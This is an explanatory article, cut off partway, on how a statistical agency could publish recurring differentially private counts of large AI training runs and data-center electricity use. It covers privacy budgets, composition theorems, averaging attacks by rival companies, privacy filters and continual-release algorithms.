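# Privacy budgets for recurring public statistics on large AI training runs

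## Statistics on large training runs and the idea of a privacy budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn from them about a single member. The publisher adds random noise to each figure before releasing it, and a number written ε (epsilon) caps how much the release can reveal. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined the standard in 2006, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. Further releases about the same members can reveal more, so a publisher who wants the limit to hold for years has to set a total ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the releases.

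Published statistics can describe companies as well as people. Governments have begun to ask AI developers about their largest training runs (the computations in which a model learns from data) and the data centers where those runs take place. Regulators usually measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the thresholds that recur in law are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A body that published a quarterly count of such runs would release facts about a handful of companies forty times in ten years.

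### What companies file and what agencies publish

The reports that companies file in confidence and the statistics that an agency publishes carry different risks, though debates about AI transparency often conflate them. A filing can leak, or an official can misuse it, and the remedies are access rules and penalties. Differential privacy deals only with the risks of publication, which arise because a published statistic is available to everyone, including the companies' rivals, and cannot be taken back.

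The most detailed American plan for filings on training runs came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required US companies to notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring or building a large computing cluster, defined as machines linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at its peak, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below peak, so a month or so is more realistic, but a company could still start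 and finish a reportable run between two quarterly notices.

Notices would have been due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions about safety tests, physical and digital security, and who held the model's weights (the numbers a model has learned), and the company would have had thirty days to answer. A company that had filed once and then had nothing to report would have had to say so in each of the next seven quarters, which would have let statisticians distinguish a true zero from a missing answer.

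The proposed rule did not provide for publishing a count or any other information. BIS asked for comments on how to collect and store the sensitive material, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is a state law that applies to developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must also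 produce an annual report on critical safety incidents with "anonymized and aggregated information". The law does not require statistics on compute. Its definitions do not cover the word "anonymized", and the reporting clause does not set a minimum number of companies behind a figure. Because so few developers are in scope, someone who follows the news may be able to identify the company behind a figure such as "two incidents last year".

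Under the corresponding duty in the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025).

Official statistics on data centers' electricity use are much closer to existing than official statistics on training runs. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, launched voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area. It identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each about the energy use of at least one site, including its power sources, servers and cooling (EIA 2026). EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that it expected to finish the pilots by September 30, 2026 and planned a mandatory survey afterwards.

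On November 27, EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every US data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would have about 1,400 respondents and begin in 2027, with results published only in aggregate under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. Comments are due by January 26, 2027, and the notice leaves open whether answering will be compulsory. Congress may also have passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to another EIA form, EIA-861, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

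A national total over 1,400 sites reveals little about any one of them, but a table by state and size class would reveal more, because some cells would cover only one or two sites.

Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers non-federal data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. Operators would report their monthly electricity and water use, along with peak demand, backup generators and power contracts. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would post the individual reports on their websites every year, without aggregating them. The bill would also void any nondisclosure agreement that prevented this disclosure. Attorneys at King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*,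 2026). A companion bill, S.5061, would create a public registry of frontier models.

U.S. Senator Richard Durbin's S.4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, uses the same 25-megawatt threshold and collects much of the same data, but the public would get only regional totals, without anything the agencies judged proprietary. This difference determines whether a privacy budget would be useful. If S.5054 became law, adding noise to a table of data-center electricity use would protect nothing, because the exact figures would already be public. Under S.4213, differential privacy would be one way for the agencies to meet the bill's requirements.

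### Who wants the figures, and who does not

The public has a clear interest in electricity statistics. In a March 2026 letter to EIA, senators called comprehensive information essential for accurate grid planning (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a brief for mandatory disclosure, argues that without such information grid operators rely on cautious, costly assumptions and consumers pay for the spare capacity. Researchers also lack good data. The brief cites estimates of the electricity used for one chatbot query that differ more than twelvefold, from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

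The case for counting training runs has more to do with regulation. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use compute thresholds to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. To do that, a regulator needs to know how many models exceed a given threshold and how fast that number is growing. Voters and legislators have a simpler interest in knowing whether a handful of firms is scaling up or slowing down.

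Companies guard this information closely. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among the developers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated its compute. The reasons are probably commercial in part. The date of a large run hints at the date of the next product, its size shows what the company can afford, and a quiet year may point to a failed run or a lost chip order. Security is another reason, and SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. Data center operators presumably sign nondisclosure agreements, since Senator Warner saw a need for a clause voiding them.

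Publishing only totals might be a fair compromise with thousands of companies, but it fails with a handful because each company can subtract its own number. If the total is five and a company made three of the runs itself, it knows that its competitors made the other two. If it has only one serious competitor, it knows that competitor made both. The extreme case, in which one company accounts for the whole total, has already occurred. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, so a national total for that month would have been a statistic about xAI alone.

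### How many large runs there are

Noise matters more when a count is small. An error of two is a minor problem in a count of 200 but makes a count of three useless.

The best available figures for the threshold of 10^26 operations are projections that Epoch AI, a research group, made in May 2025. Its median projection is about 10 models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range from its conservative to its aggressive scenario is wide, at roughly 10 to 80 models for 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030. For the lower threshold of 10^25 operations, an undated Epoch AI tally lists 33 publicly disclosed models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

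These numbers are cumulative, but a quarterly report would mostly cover new runs. On the median path, about 20 models cross the 10^26 line during 2026, or about five a quarter and fewer than two a month. Over the following three years, the average rises to about 17 a quarter. An official count would probably be higher than Epoch AI's, which includes only notable, publicly known models and so leaves out runs that companies abandon or keep private. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later post-training refinements as one, so an agency that counted each refinement separately would get a different series. Still, quarterly counts for the next year or two would be in single digits or not much higher.

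### The definition

Imagine two versions of the filings that an agency holds, D and D′. They are identical except that one protected unit, for instance one training run, is present in D and missing from D′. The agency feeds its filings into a procedure M, which computes a count, adds random noise and publishes the result. Because of the noise, the same filings can lead to many different published numbers, each with its own probability. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

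Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, whatever the agency publishes would have been almost as likely if the run had never happened.

Epsilon (ε) sets how close "almost" is. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the run can make any published result at most about ten percent more likely. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee is weak. Delta (δ) is an allowance for the bound to fail, and even a small δ can permit a serious disclosure. A procedure that prints every filing in full one time in a million and otherwise prints nothing satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. So δ has to be tiny, and many procedures set it to zero.

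The definition does not specify the unit to be protected, and this choice matters as much as epsilon. The unit can be one training run, one company's activity in a given period, or a company's whole history in the series. If the unit is a single run, nobody can tell with confidence whether that run took place, but a rival may still learn that the company behind it is very active. Protecting the company's whole history hides that too, but requires adding much more noise.

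How much of the privacy budget a statistic uses depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one protected unit can change the published numbers. For a count of runs, with one run as the protected unit, the sensitivity is 1. If the unit is a company's activity in a quarter, the sensitivity is the largest number of runs a company could make in that quarter. The agency has to set a limit on this number. It might count at most four runs per company, which would make the sensitivity 4.

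Sums are harder to publish privately than counts because one enormous run can change a sum by almost any amount. To publish the total number of operations across all runs above 10^26, an agency would have to cap each run's contribution, say at 10^27. The sensitivity would then be 10^27, and the noise at ε = 1 would typically be as large as the combined total of ten runs that just cross the threshold. In a quarter with five such runs, the noise would be about twice the true total.

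Given the sensitivity Δ, the standard recipe for a single number is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve around zero. Its density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b sets the typical size of the noise, and the recipe sets b = Δ/ε. The proof takes a few lines:

- Let the true counts under D and D′ be c and c′. They differ by at most Δ.
- The density of a published value y is proportional to e^(−|y − c|/b) under D and to e^(−|y − c′|/b) under D′.
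- The ratio of the two is e^((|y − c′| − |y − c|)/b). By the triangle inequality it cannot exceed e^(|c − c′|/b), which is at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

The bound holds for every y, so δ can be zero.

Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve, is the main alternative. It always needs a positive δ, because the ratio between the two cases grows without limit far into the tails. A standard formula, valid for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation at Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With Δ = 1, δ of one in a million and ε just under 1, the standard deviation is about 5.3, against 1.4 for Laplace noise. More careful calculations lower the Gaussian figure somewhat. Gaussian noise is a worse choice for a single count, but statistical agencies use it because its privacy losses add up more slowly when a publisher releases many numbers.

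The scheme is also practical because anyone can process a published noisy number in any way without further loss of privacy, provided they do not go back to the filings. Specialists call this property post-processing. If a function g is applied to the published value, the result falls in a set T exactly when the published value falls in the set of values that g sends to T. The definition already covers every set of published values, so the guarantee also holds for the result. An agency can therefore round its figure, replace a negative count with zero, draw a chart or compute a growth rate without using more of the privacy budget. A rival cannot undo the guarantee either, however much computing power it applies to the published number.

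### Noise in one quarterly count

Suppose companies made five runs above 10^26 operations in some quarter, the protected unit is one run, and the agency chooses ε = 1. The scale of the Laplace noise is then 1. If the agency draws noise of +1.3, the noisy count is 6.3, which the agency rounds to 6 before publishing.

With this much noise, the rounded figure is correct about 39 percent of the time, off by one 38 percent of the time, off by two 14 percent, and off by three or more 8 percent. A reader who sees 6 can be fairly sure that the true count is between 3 and 9, but can't tell whether the quarter had more runs than the previous one if that one was reported as 5 or 6. At 17 runs a quarter, the same noise would be tolerable for most purposes.

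Suppose a rival knows about every run that quarter except one, and thinks it equally likely that a certain competitor did or did not complete that run. The true count is then either 5 or 4. An exact total would show which, but the noisy value of 6.3 is only evidence. It is closer to 5 than to 4, and by the formula above it is e, or 2.72, times as likely if the run took place. The rival's odds therefore move from 1:1 to 2.72:1, which raises the rival's belief that the run took place from 50 percent to 73 percent. No published value could raise it further. A value of 4.5, halfway between 4 and 5, would leave the belief at 50 percent, and any value below 4 would lower it to 27 percent.

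Epsilon limits only how much the statistic can change a rival's odds, so how sure the rival ends up also depends on how sure it was before. A rival that was already 90 percent sure of the run, perhaps from a leak or from satellite pictures of a new data center, could end up 96 percent sure. One that thought the run had a 10 percent chance could get to 23 percent at most. If the company doing the run announces it in a press release, the agency has broken no promise, because the knowledge did not come from the statistic.

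Stronger protection costs accuracy in direct proportion. The figures below are for a count with sensitivity 1 and Laplace noise.

| ε | Odds change by at most a factor of | A 50% belief rises to at most | Published count falls within this distance of the truth 95% of the time (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 6 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 3 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 1.5 |
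| 5 | 148 | 99% | 0.6 |

For a true count of five, the top row adds too much noise for the published count to be useful to the public, and the bottom row gives companies too little protection. Any workable choice lies between them and is still an uncomfortable compromise between accuracy and privacy. If the agency protected all of a company's runs in a quarter, up to a limit of four, every distance in the last column would be four times as large. At ε = 1, the published count could then easily be off by ten when the true count was five.

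### An example series

No government is known to publish statistics on large training runs with differential privacy. Neither the BIS proposal nor SB 53 provides for publishing a count of runs in any form, and the one federal survey now being developed covers electricity. American practice has also moved away from adding noise to statistics, which a June 2026 order banned at two federal statistical agencies. Privacy budgets for compute reports can therefore be discussed only as possible designs, and the census is the closest large precedent.

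An agency or industry body could count the training runs above 10^26 operations and publish the number for ten years, in either 40 quarterly or 120 monthly reports. Monthly reports would be timelier, but on Epoch AI's median path for 2026 each would cover fewer than two new runs, and at ε = 1 the noise would often be as large as the count. A company that trains models often could also appear in as many as 120 reports. If the protected unit is that company's whole history, the privacy losses from separate reports add up, so an ε of 1 for each report means an ε greater than 1 for the series.

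## When a new report costs privacy, and how the costs add up

Forty quarterly reports can cause a protected unit forty times as much privacy loss as one report, or no more than one report would, depending on how many of the forty the unit can affect.

A series of exact figures can reveal something that no single figure does. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that pays for its staff's health care and regularly sees how many of them are in treatment for cancer. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count goes up on the day a new employee joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is in treatment. An AI company could use exact counts of training runs in the same way, by checking whether they rise in the quarter when a competitor's new data center comes online.

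### A run that appears in one report

Suppose the protected unit is a single training run and the agency counts each run only in the quarter when it starts. Removing a run then lowers one of the 40 counts by 1 and doesn't change the other 39. If the agency adds independent Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count, the probability of any particular sequence of 40 published numbers is a product of 40 factors, one for each count. Removing the run multiplies or divides one factor by at most e^ε, so the whole series is ε-differentially private, with the same ε as a single report. Specialists call this parallel composition.

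The same result follows from sensitivity. Steinke notes that a publisher can scale the noise to the total change that one unit can cause across all the published numbers. Here that total is 1, whether the series has forty reports or four hundred. An agency with this design never uses up its privacy budget, because a training run that starts in 2035 has not affected any earlier report.

The privacy loss can exceed ε when one change affects the counts for more than one quarter. For example, moving a run's start from March to April changes both the first-quarter and the second-quarter count, so a rival trying to learn the start month can cause a loss of up to 2ε. One run can also delay others. A company with a single large cluster may have to wait for one run to end before it starts the next, so without the first run, all the later ones might have started a quarter earlier. Parallel composition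 protects whether a run is in the filings, but not everything the run caused, such as these delays. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in systems that accept one record at a time, where an extra record pushes the following ones back until there is a free slot. The usual privacy definition does not cover such a shift because it compares two streams that differ at a single moment.

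### Runs that appear in several reports

Many useful statistics would count the same run more than once. For example, if an agency published the number of runs in progress during each quarter, the privacy loss would depend on how long runs last.

Training runs for notable models have grown longer by a factor of 1.2 per year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, which excludes models fine-tuned from others. By the mid-2020s, large runs often took up to 90 days. A 90-day run overlaps two quarters almost regardless of when it starts, and about four calendar months. After three more years of growth at the same rate, it would last about 155 days and appear in two or three quarterly reports, or six or seven monthly ones. If every report used fresh noise at ε = 0.5, the privacy loss for that run would be at most 1.5 in the quarterly series and 3.5 in the monthly one.

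Runs may not get much longer than that. Emberson and Edelman (2025) forecast that frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027. Epoch AI fitted the trend behind this forecast to 38 models released after 2020 with known training times, and estimated a limit on run length from the pace of progress in chips, algorithms and budgets. A developer that commits to a very long run forgoes the better chips and algorithms that arrive in the meantime. The forecast uses a simple model and a small dataset, so an agency planning for ten years should leave some margin.

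The agency could reduce the overlap by counting only the runs in progress on the last day of each quarter. A 90-day run would then appear at most once and a 155-day run at most twice. But the statistic would leave out any run that starts after one of those dates and finishes before the next.

A run raises the count once, when it starts, and lowers it once, when it ends, however long it lasts. Another method, from *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (Andersson, Jain and Sivakumar, 2026), takes advantage of this by adding noise that is correlated from one report to the next. Its error grows with the square root of the number of times an item can enter or leave the count, which is two for a run that never pauses.

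Privacy loss adds up fastest for running totals, because a run from the first quarter is counted in every later total. If an agency adds fresh noise to each of forty totals, that run's privacy loss is 40ε. The agency can avoid this by adding up the noisy quarterly counts it has already published, which is post-processing and therefore causes no further privacy loss. However, the errors in those counts also add up, so at ε = 1 the total after forty quarters would have a standard deviation of about 9. Correlated noise can reduce this error.

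The privacy loss from revisions is easier to overlook. If a company corrects an old filing and the agency publishes a new noisy count for that quarter, every run in the quarter loses more privacy. An agency that only wants to reprint an old figure should reuse the noisy number it already published.

### Protecting a company

*A glossary of differential privacy terms* uses the name continual release for a system that keeps receiving data and publishing updated statistics. The privacy guarantee for such a system has to cover all the output together, typically at the event level or the user level. For statistics on training runs, event-level protection covers a single run, and user-level protection covers a company's whole history.

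Event-level protection can be weak for anyone who appears often in the data. According to Captain Compliance's summary, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends user-level protection as the safest default in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines also warn, according to the summary, that event-level protection can fail people with many data points, such as someone who buys a latte every day. A frontier AI developer also has many data points. If it starts one run each quarter for ten years and each run has a guarantee of ε = 0.5, the guarantee for its whole history weakens to ε = 20.

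Protecting the whole history takes far more noise. With a cap of four runs per company each quarter, one company could change the forty counts by 160 in total, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise on each count would need a scale of 160. If the agency instead counts at most 20 runs per company over the whole decade, a scale of 20 is enough, however the company spreads them out. But the agency would then have to stop counting the most active developer's runs once they reached the cap, and even a scale of 20 is too much noise for a quarterly count of five.

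The remaining option is to protect each company's activity in one quarter. Every quarter then has its own protected units, so parallel composition applies again, and the agency needs noise for four runs instead of 160. A rival cannot tell with confidence what the company did in a given quarter, but over several years the rival can work out that the company trains large models all the time. Some designs protect activity over any period of, say, a year, which leads to budgets that renew.

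### The averaging attack

The simplest way to exploit repeated reports is to average them. Suppose the agency reprints the count for the first quarter of 2027 in all forty reports and, by mistake, draws new, independent noise each time. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel, so averaging the forty versions divides the standard deviation by √40, or about 6.3. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, it drops from 1.4 to 0.22. The rounded average then gives the true count about 97 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a single report.

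Reprinting the old noisy figure prevents this version of the attack, but a second version works on figures for forty different quarters. A rival that knows the other companies' runs can subtract them from each published count and average the remainders. This average estimates how many runs its competitor starts per quarter, with the same small error of 0.22, even though any single report reveals little about the competitor.

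### Adding up the worst case

Basic composition is the rule that the epsilons add:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

The proof is the same as for parallel composition, except that every report may now depend on the protected unit. Each report contributes a factor of at most e^ε to the ratio of probabilities, and the factors multiply. Forty reports at ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 4.0.

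The rule also holds across publishers. If an industry body and a government agency both publish noisy counts of the same runs, the privacy losses add up even if neither knows about the other's series. Steinke considers this a strength of differential privacy, because organizations don't have to coordinate to keep a joint guarantee. However, the joint guarantee is weaker than the one either of them advertises.

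Steinke also shows that nobody can improve on the sum without relaxing the definition. With Laplace noise, the loss reaches the full 4.0 when all forty published figures lie above the true counts. That requires forty positive noise draws, which has a probability of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The sum is correct, but it reflects an event that will never happen in practice. The agency can get a tighter bound if it accepts a tiny probability δ that the loss exceeds it.

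### Why the losses partly cancel

In the earlier example, a rival knows every run but one and wants to tell a count of 5 from a count of 4. If the run took place and ε = 0.1, the noise is positive half the time, which puts the published figure above 5 and moves the rival's odds toward the truth by the full factor of e^0.1. In about 45 percent of cases, the noise pushes the figure below 4, and the odds move away from the truth by the same factor. In the remaining 5 percent, the figure falls between 4 and 5.

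The privacy loss is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Each report can cause a loss of at most 0.1, but the average is only about 0.005 because misleading reports nearly balance informative ones. Over forty reports, the average losses add up to 0.2, and chance variation typically shifts the total by 0.6 in either direction. The total is therefore usually far below the maximum of 4.

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. In Steinke's account of the original result, k reports with the same ε are together (ε_total, δ)-differentially private, with

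ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

The first term covers the average privacy loss, which grows in proportion to the number of reports. The second allows for losses above that average by chance, and grows with the square root of the number of reports. When ε is small, the second term dominates, so publishing four times as many reports only slightly more than doubles the total privacy loss.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, found a tidier way to keep the accounts. Their version, zero-concentrated differential privacy, limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss Z with one number, ρ. It requires that the average of e^(tZ) be at most e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0. Roughly, large losses must be as rare as they would be under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The rules for using it are short:

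- The ρ of a series is the sum of the ρ of its reports.
- A report that satisfies ε-differential privacy has a ρ of at most ε²/2.
- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, on a statistic with sensitivity Δ, has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
- A total of ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ above zero.

The last rule follows from Bun and Steinke's result that the privacy loss exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the formula.

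Forty reports at ε = 0.1 each have ρ = 0.005, so the series has ρ = 0.2. With δ at one in a million, ln(1/δ) is about 13.8, and the formula gives a total ε of 0.2 + 2√(0.2 × 13.8), or about 3.5.

### The numbers for the example series

Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath later proved the best possible bound when only the ε of each report is known. Their proof replaces every report with the most revealing one that its ε permits. When δ is zero for each report, this amounts to a yes-or-no tip about the protected unit that is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The tip is right 52.5 percent of the time at ε = 0.1 and 62 percent at ε = 0.5. The bound then follows from counting how many tips out of forty are likely to be right.

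The table compares the total ε for a unit that can change every count by 1, with δ = 10^−6 for the whole series.

| Reports | ε per report | Basic composition | Advanced composition (2010) | Through ρ | Best possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 12 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 17 |

For forty reports at ε = 0.1, the advanced methods barely lower the total. For 120 monthly reports at the same ε, they lower it from 12 to between 5 and 7. For forty reports at ε = 0.5, basic composition gives a smaller total than either the 2010 theorem or ρ. At this δ, it gives a smaller total than ρ for any series of 27 or fewer reports, whatever the ε. All of these bounds are valid, so an agency should calculate every one it can and use the smallest.

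The best possible bound is harder to compute when the reports have different epsilons. Steinke cites a proof by Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan that computing it exactly is then intractable in general, although good approximations can be computed quickly.

Over a long series of reports, an agency can reduce the total privacy loss further by using Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 14. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation has a ρ of 0.0025 per report, half the figure the general rule gives for ε = 0.1. The total ε for forty reports is then 2.5 by the simple conversion and 2.0 by Steinke's exact formula for Gaussian noise.

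Bun and Steinke show that a guarantee of ρ for one run becomes k²ρ for a group of k runs. The bound on privacy loss is therefore 16ρ for a company with four runs in the same quarter, compared with ρ for a company with one. If the four runs fall in different quarters with independent noise, the bound is only 4ρ. Under plain ε-differential privacy, the bound for four runs is 4ε in both cases.

None of this makes a quarterly count useful if it protects whole companies with fresh noise each quarter. Suppose the agency sets a generous total of ε = 4 over ten years and no company ever starts more than one large run per quarter. With Laplace noise, 95 percent of the published counts would fall within 30 of the true count, and with Gaussian noise planned through ρ, within about 17. With true counts of five to twenty a quarter, neither series would be worth publishing.

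### Tables chosen along the way

The calculations above are for a schedule fixed in advance, but agencies rarely keep to one. If the number of runs seems to drop, legislators may ask for a breakdown by region or type of chip, and the agency will want to use some of its privacy budget to answer. Under ordinary composition theorems, the agency can choose the subject of a later table after seeing earlier results, but it must fix the number of tables and the ε of each in advance.

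*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter keeps the total privacy loss within a fixed budget by adding up the loss before each new table and returning "continue" or "halt". An agency that has promised companies a limit needs a filter. A privacy odometer has no budget and shows an upper bound on the loss so far, which must hold at every moment with high probability. It suits an auditor who wants to know how much privacy has been used up by an agency that never set a limit.

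Rogers and colleagues prove that both can be built by putting the amounts actually spent into the formula for basic composition, but not into the one for advanced composition. It is therefore not safe to use whichever formula gives the smallest total. The cumulative loss rises and falls with the noise, and the 2010 theorem bounds its likely value after a number of reports fixed in advance. That bound can fail when someone watches the results and waits to stop until the loss is unusually high.

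Rogers and colleagues built a filter that matched advanced composition except for larger constants, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed the difference in the constants. To run a filter with ρ, the agency just adds the ρ of each proposed table to the total and refuses any table that would push the total over the limit. Odometers cannot be quite as accurate, because their bounds must hold at every possible stopping time. Whitehouse and colleagues built odometers that come close, with an extra factor that grows extremely slowly.

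In the example series, a filter with a limit of ε = 4 and δ = 10^−6 would allow fifty reports at ε = 0.1, compared with forty under basic composition. The agency could instead publish forty headline counts and one special table at ε = 0.3, without having to decide in 2027 what that table should cover.

This flexibility has a limit. The most exact accounting method tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss instead of a single number. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) independently proved that the obvious filter based on this method can let releases exceed the privacy budget. In Tran and colleagues' counterexample, the agency has two possible follow-up releases. One helps a rival who wants to avoid false alarms, and the other helps a rival who can tolerate them. Either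 would stay within the budget if the agency had chosen it in advance, but if the choice depends on the first result, the combination can reveal more than the budget allows.

Regehr and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate cases, the exact filter is safe for every budget only if all possible combinations of releases can be ranked from least to most revealing. Ordinary ε-differentially private tables do not meet that condition, so the last column of the table above is safe only for a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds and the strictness of the budget, but a public promise should not depend on that factor staying small. Releases with Gaussian noise can always be ranked by the amount of noise relative to sensitivity, so an agency that uses only Gaussian noise can track its total privacy loss exactly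 and still choose its tables as it goes.

### When the budget runs out

When a filter returns "halt", the publisher must stop using the filings for public output about the units whose budget has run out. If the limit is ε = 4 for a company's whole history and each quarterly count uses 0.5, the budget runs out after eight reports, so a series planned for ten years would end after two years.

The agency can still post-process the old noisy figures without further privacy loss, but it may not publish a new count, and it has to be careful with informal statements too. An official who tells a journalist that last year's figure was "a bit high" has released new information about the filings without adding any noise.

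Each alternative to stopping has a drawback. The agency can raise the limit, but then companies that filed under the old one have weaker protection than they were promised, and nobody can recall the earlier reports. It can use individual privacy accounting, which Tran and colleagues trace to work by Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic, and drop only the companies that have used up their own budgets. It would then drop the largest developers first, and a count of frontier training runs without them would be misleading. Or it can restore the budget after a set time, but then it can no longer promise to protect a company's whole history.

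### Do the bounds exaggerate the risk?

A statistician could object that this is too cautious. The definition allows for a rival who knows every filing except the one in question, and basic composition allows for forty unlucky draws in a row. The statistician would say that no real observer is so well informed or so lucky, and that this caution gives the public worse statistics.

When epsilon is small, a rival typically learns much less than the limit set by basic composition. For example, a company might start one run per quarter, while a rival who knows everyone else's runs thinks it equally likely that the company follows this pattern or starts no runs at all. After forty reports at ε = 0.1, basic composition limits the rival's confidence to 98 percent. With average luck, that confidence would rise from 50 percent to only about 55 percent.

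The objection fails at ε = 0.5. The average loss per report rises roughly with the square of ε, to about 0.11, so the total over forty reports is 4.3. A rival with average luck would go from 50 percent sure to almost 99 percent sure. The formal total of 20 does exaggerate the loss, since it corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one, but a company would still have reason to worry if its competitors were almost 99 percent sure.

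Simulated attacks are another way to check. In an experiment by Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, an attacker tried to detect whether someone had inserted one extra event at the start of a stream of 10,000 steps. The attacker knew the pattern of the data in advance and used a simple statistic. To hold the attacker's advantage to 0.1, which means guessing correctly 55 percent of the time instead of 50, one counter designed for the usual definition needed about three times as much error as a counter designed for insertions, and another needed about nine times as much. The data were synthetic and the setting favored the attacker. Even so, the experiment suggests that the choice of formal definition matters in practice, because a simple attack could exploit the difference between the two.

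Such experiments cannot replace the bounds, because they test only known attacks, and anyone who later devises a better one can use it on figures already published. The assumption of a well-informed rival is also more realistic here than in a census, where nobody knows the answers of every household but one. A leading AI company knows its own training runs exactly and can infer many of its competitors' runs from their product launches.

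## Algorithms for publishing a running total

A quarterly count shows how many training runs started in one quarter. Many readers would rather know how many have started since the series began, because that number shows how fast large models are accumulating. This running total is harder to protect, because a run from the first quarter is counted in all forty totals.

Two groups published solutions in 2010. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a website where people check whether their symptoms suggest H1N1 flu, and where health officials want current information about each region. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) considered websites that repeatedly release updated statistics about their users. Earlier research had mostly dealt with a single computation on a fixed dataset. Under continual observation (or continual release), data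 arrive period by period and the privacy guarantee covers all the published figures together. Dwork and colleagues also required that, with a stated probability, every figure in the series lie within a stated distance of the truth.

### Two simple designs

Suppose the protected unit is one run, the agency counts each run in the quarter when it starts, and the whole series has a fixed total privacy budget ρ. If the agency published only one total, once, it would need Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 1/√(2ρ). For ρ = 0.2, s is about 1.6 runs, and the budget corresponds to an ε of 2.9 at δ = 10^−6 by the exact formula for Gaussian noise.

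Henzinger and Safavi's *Securing Dynamic Data* begins with the two obvious designs. One adds fresh noise to every total, and the other sums noisy quarterly counts. With forty totals, the first design needs noise √40 times as large as for a single release, or 6.3s, even on the first total, which may cover only a handful of runs.

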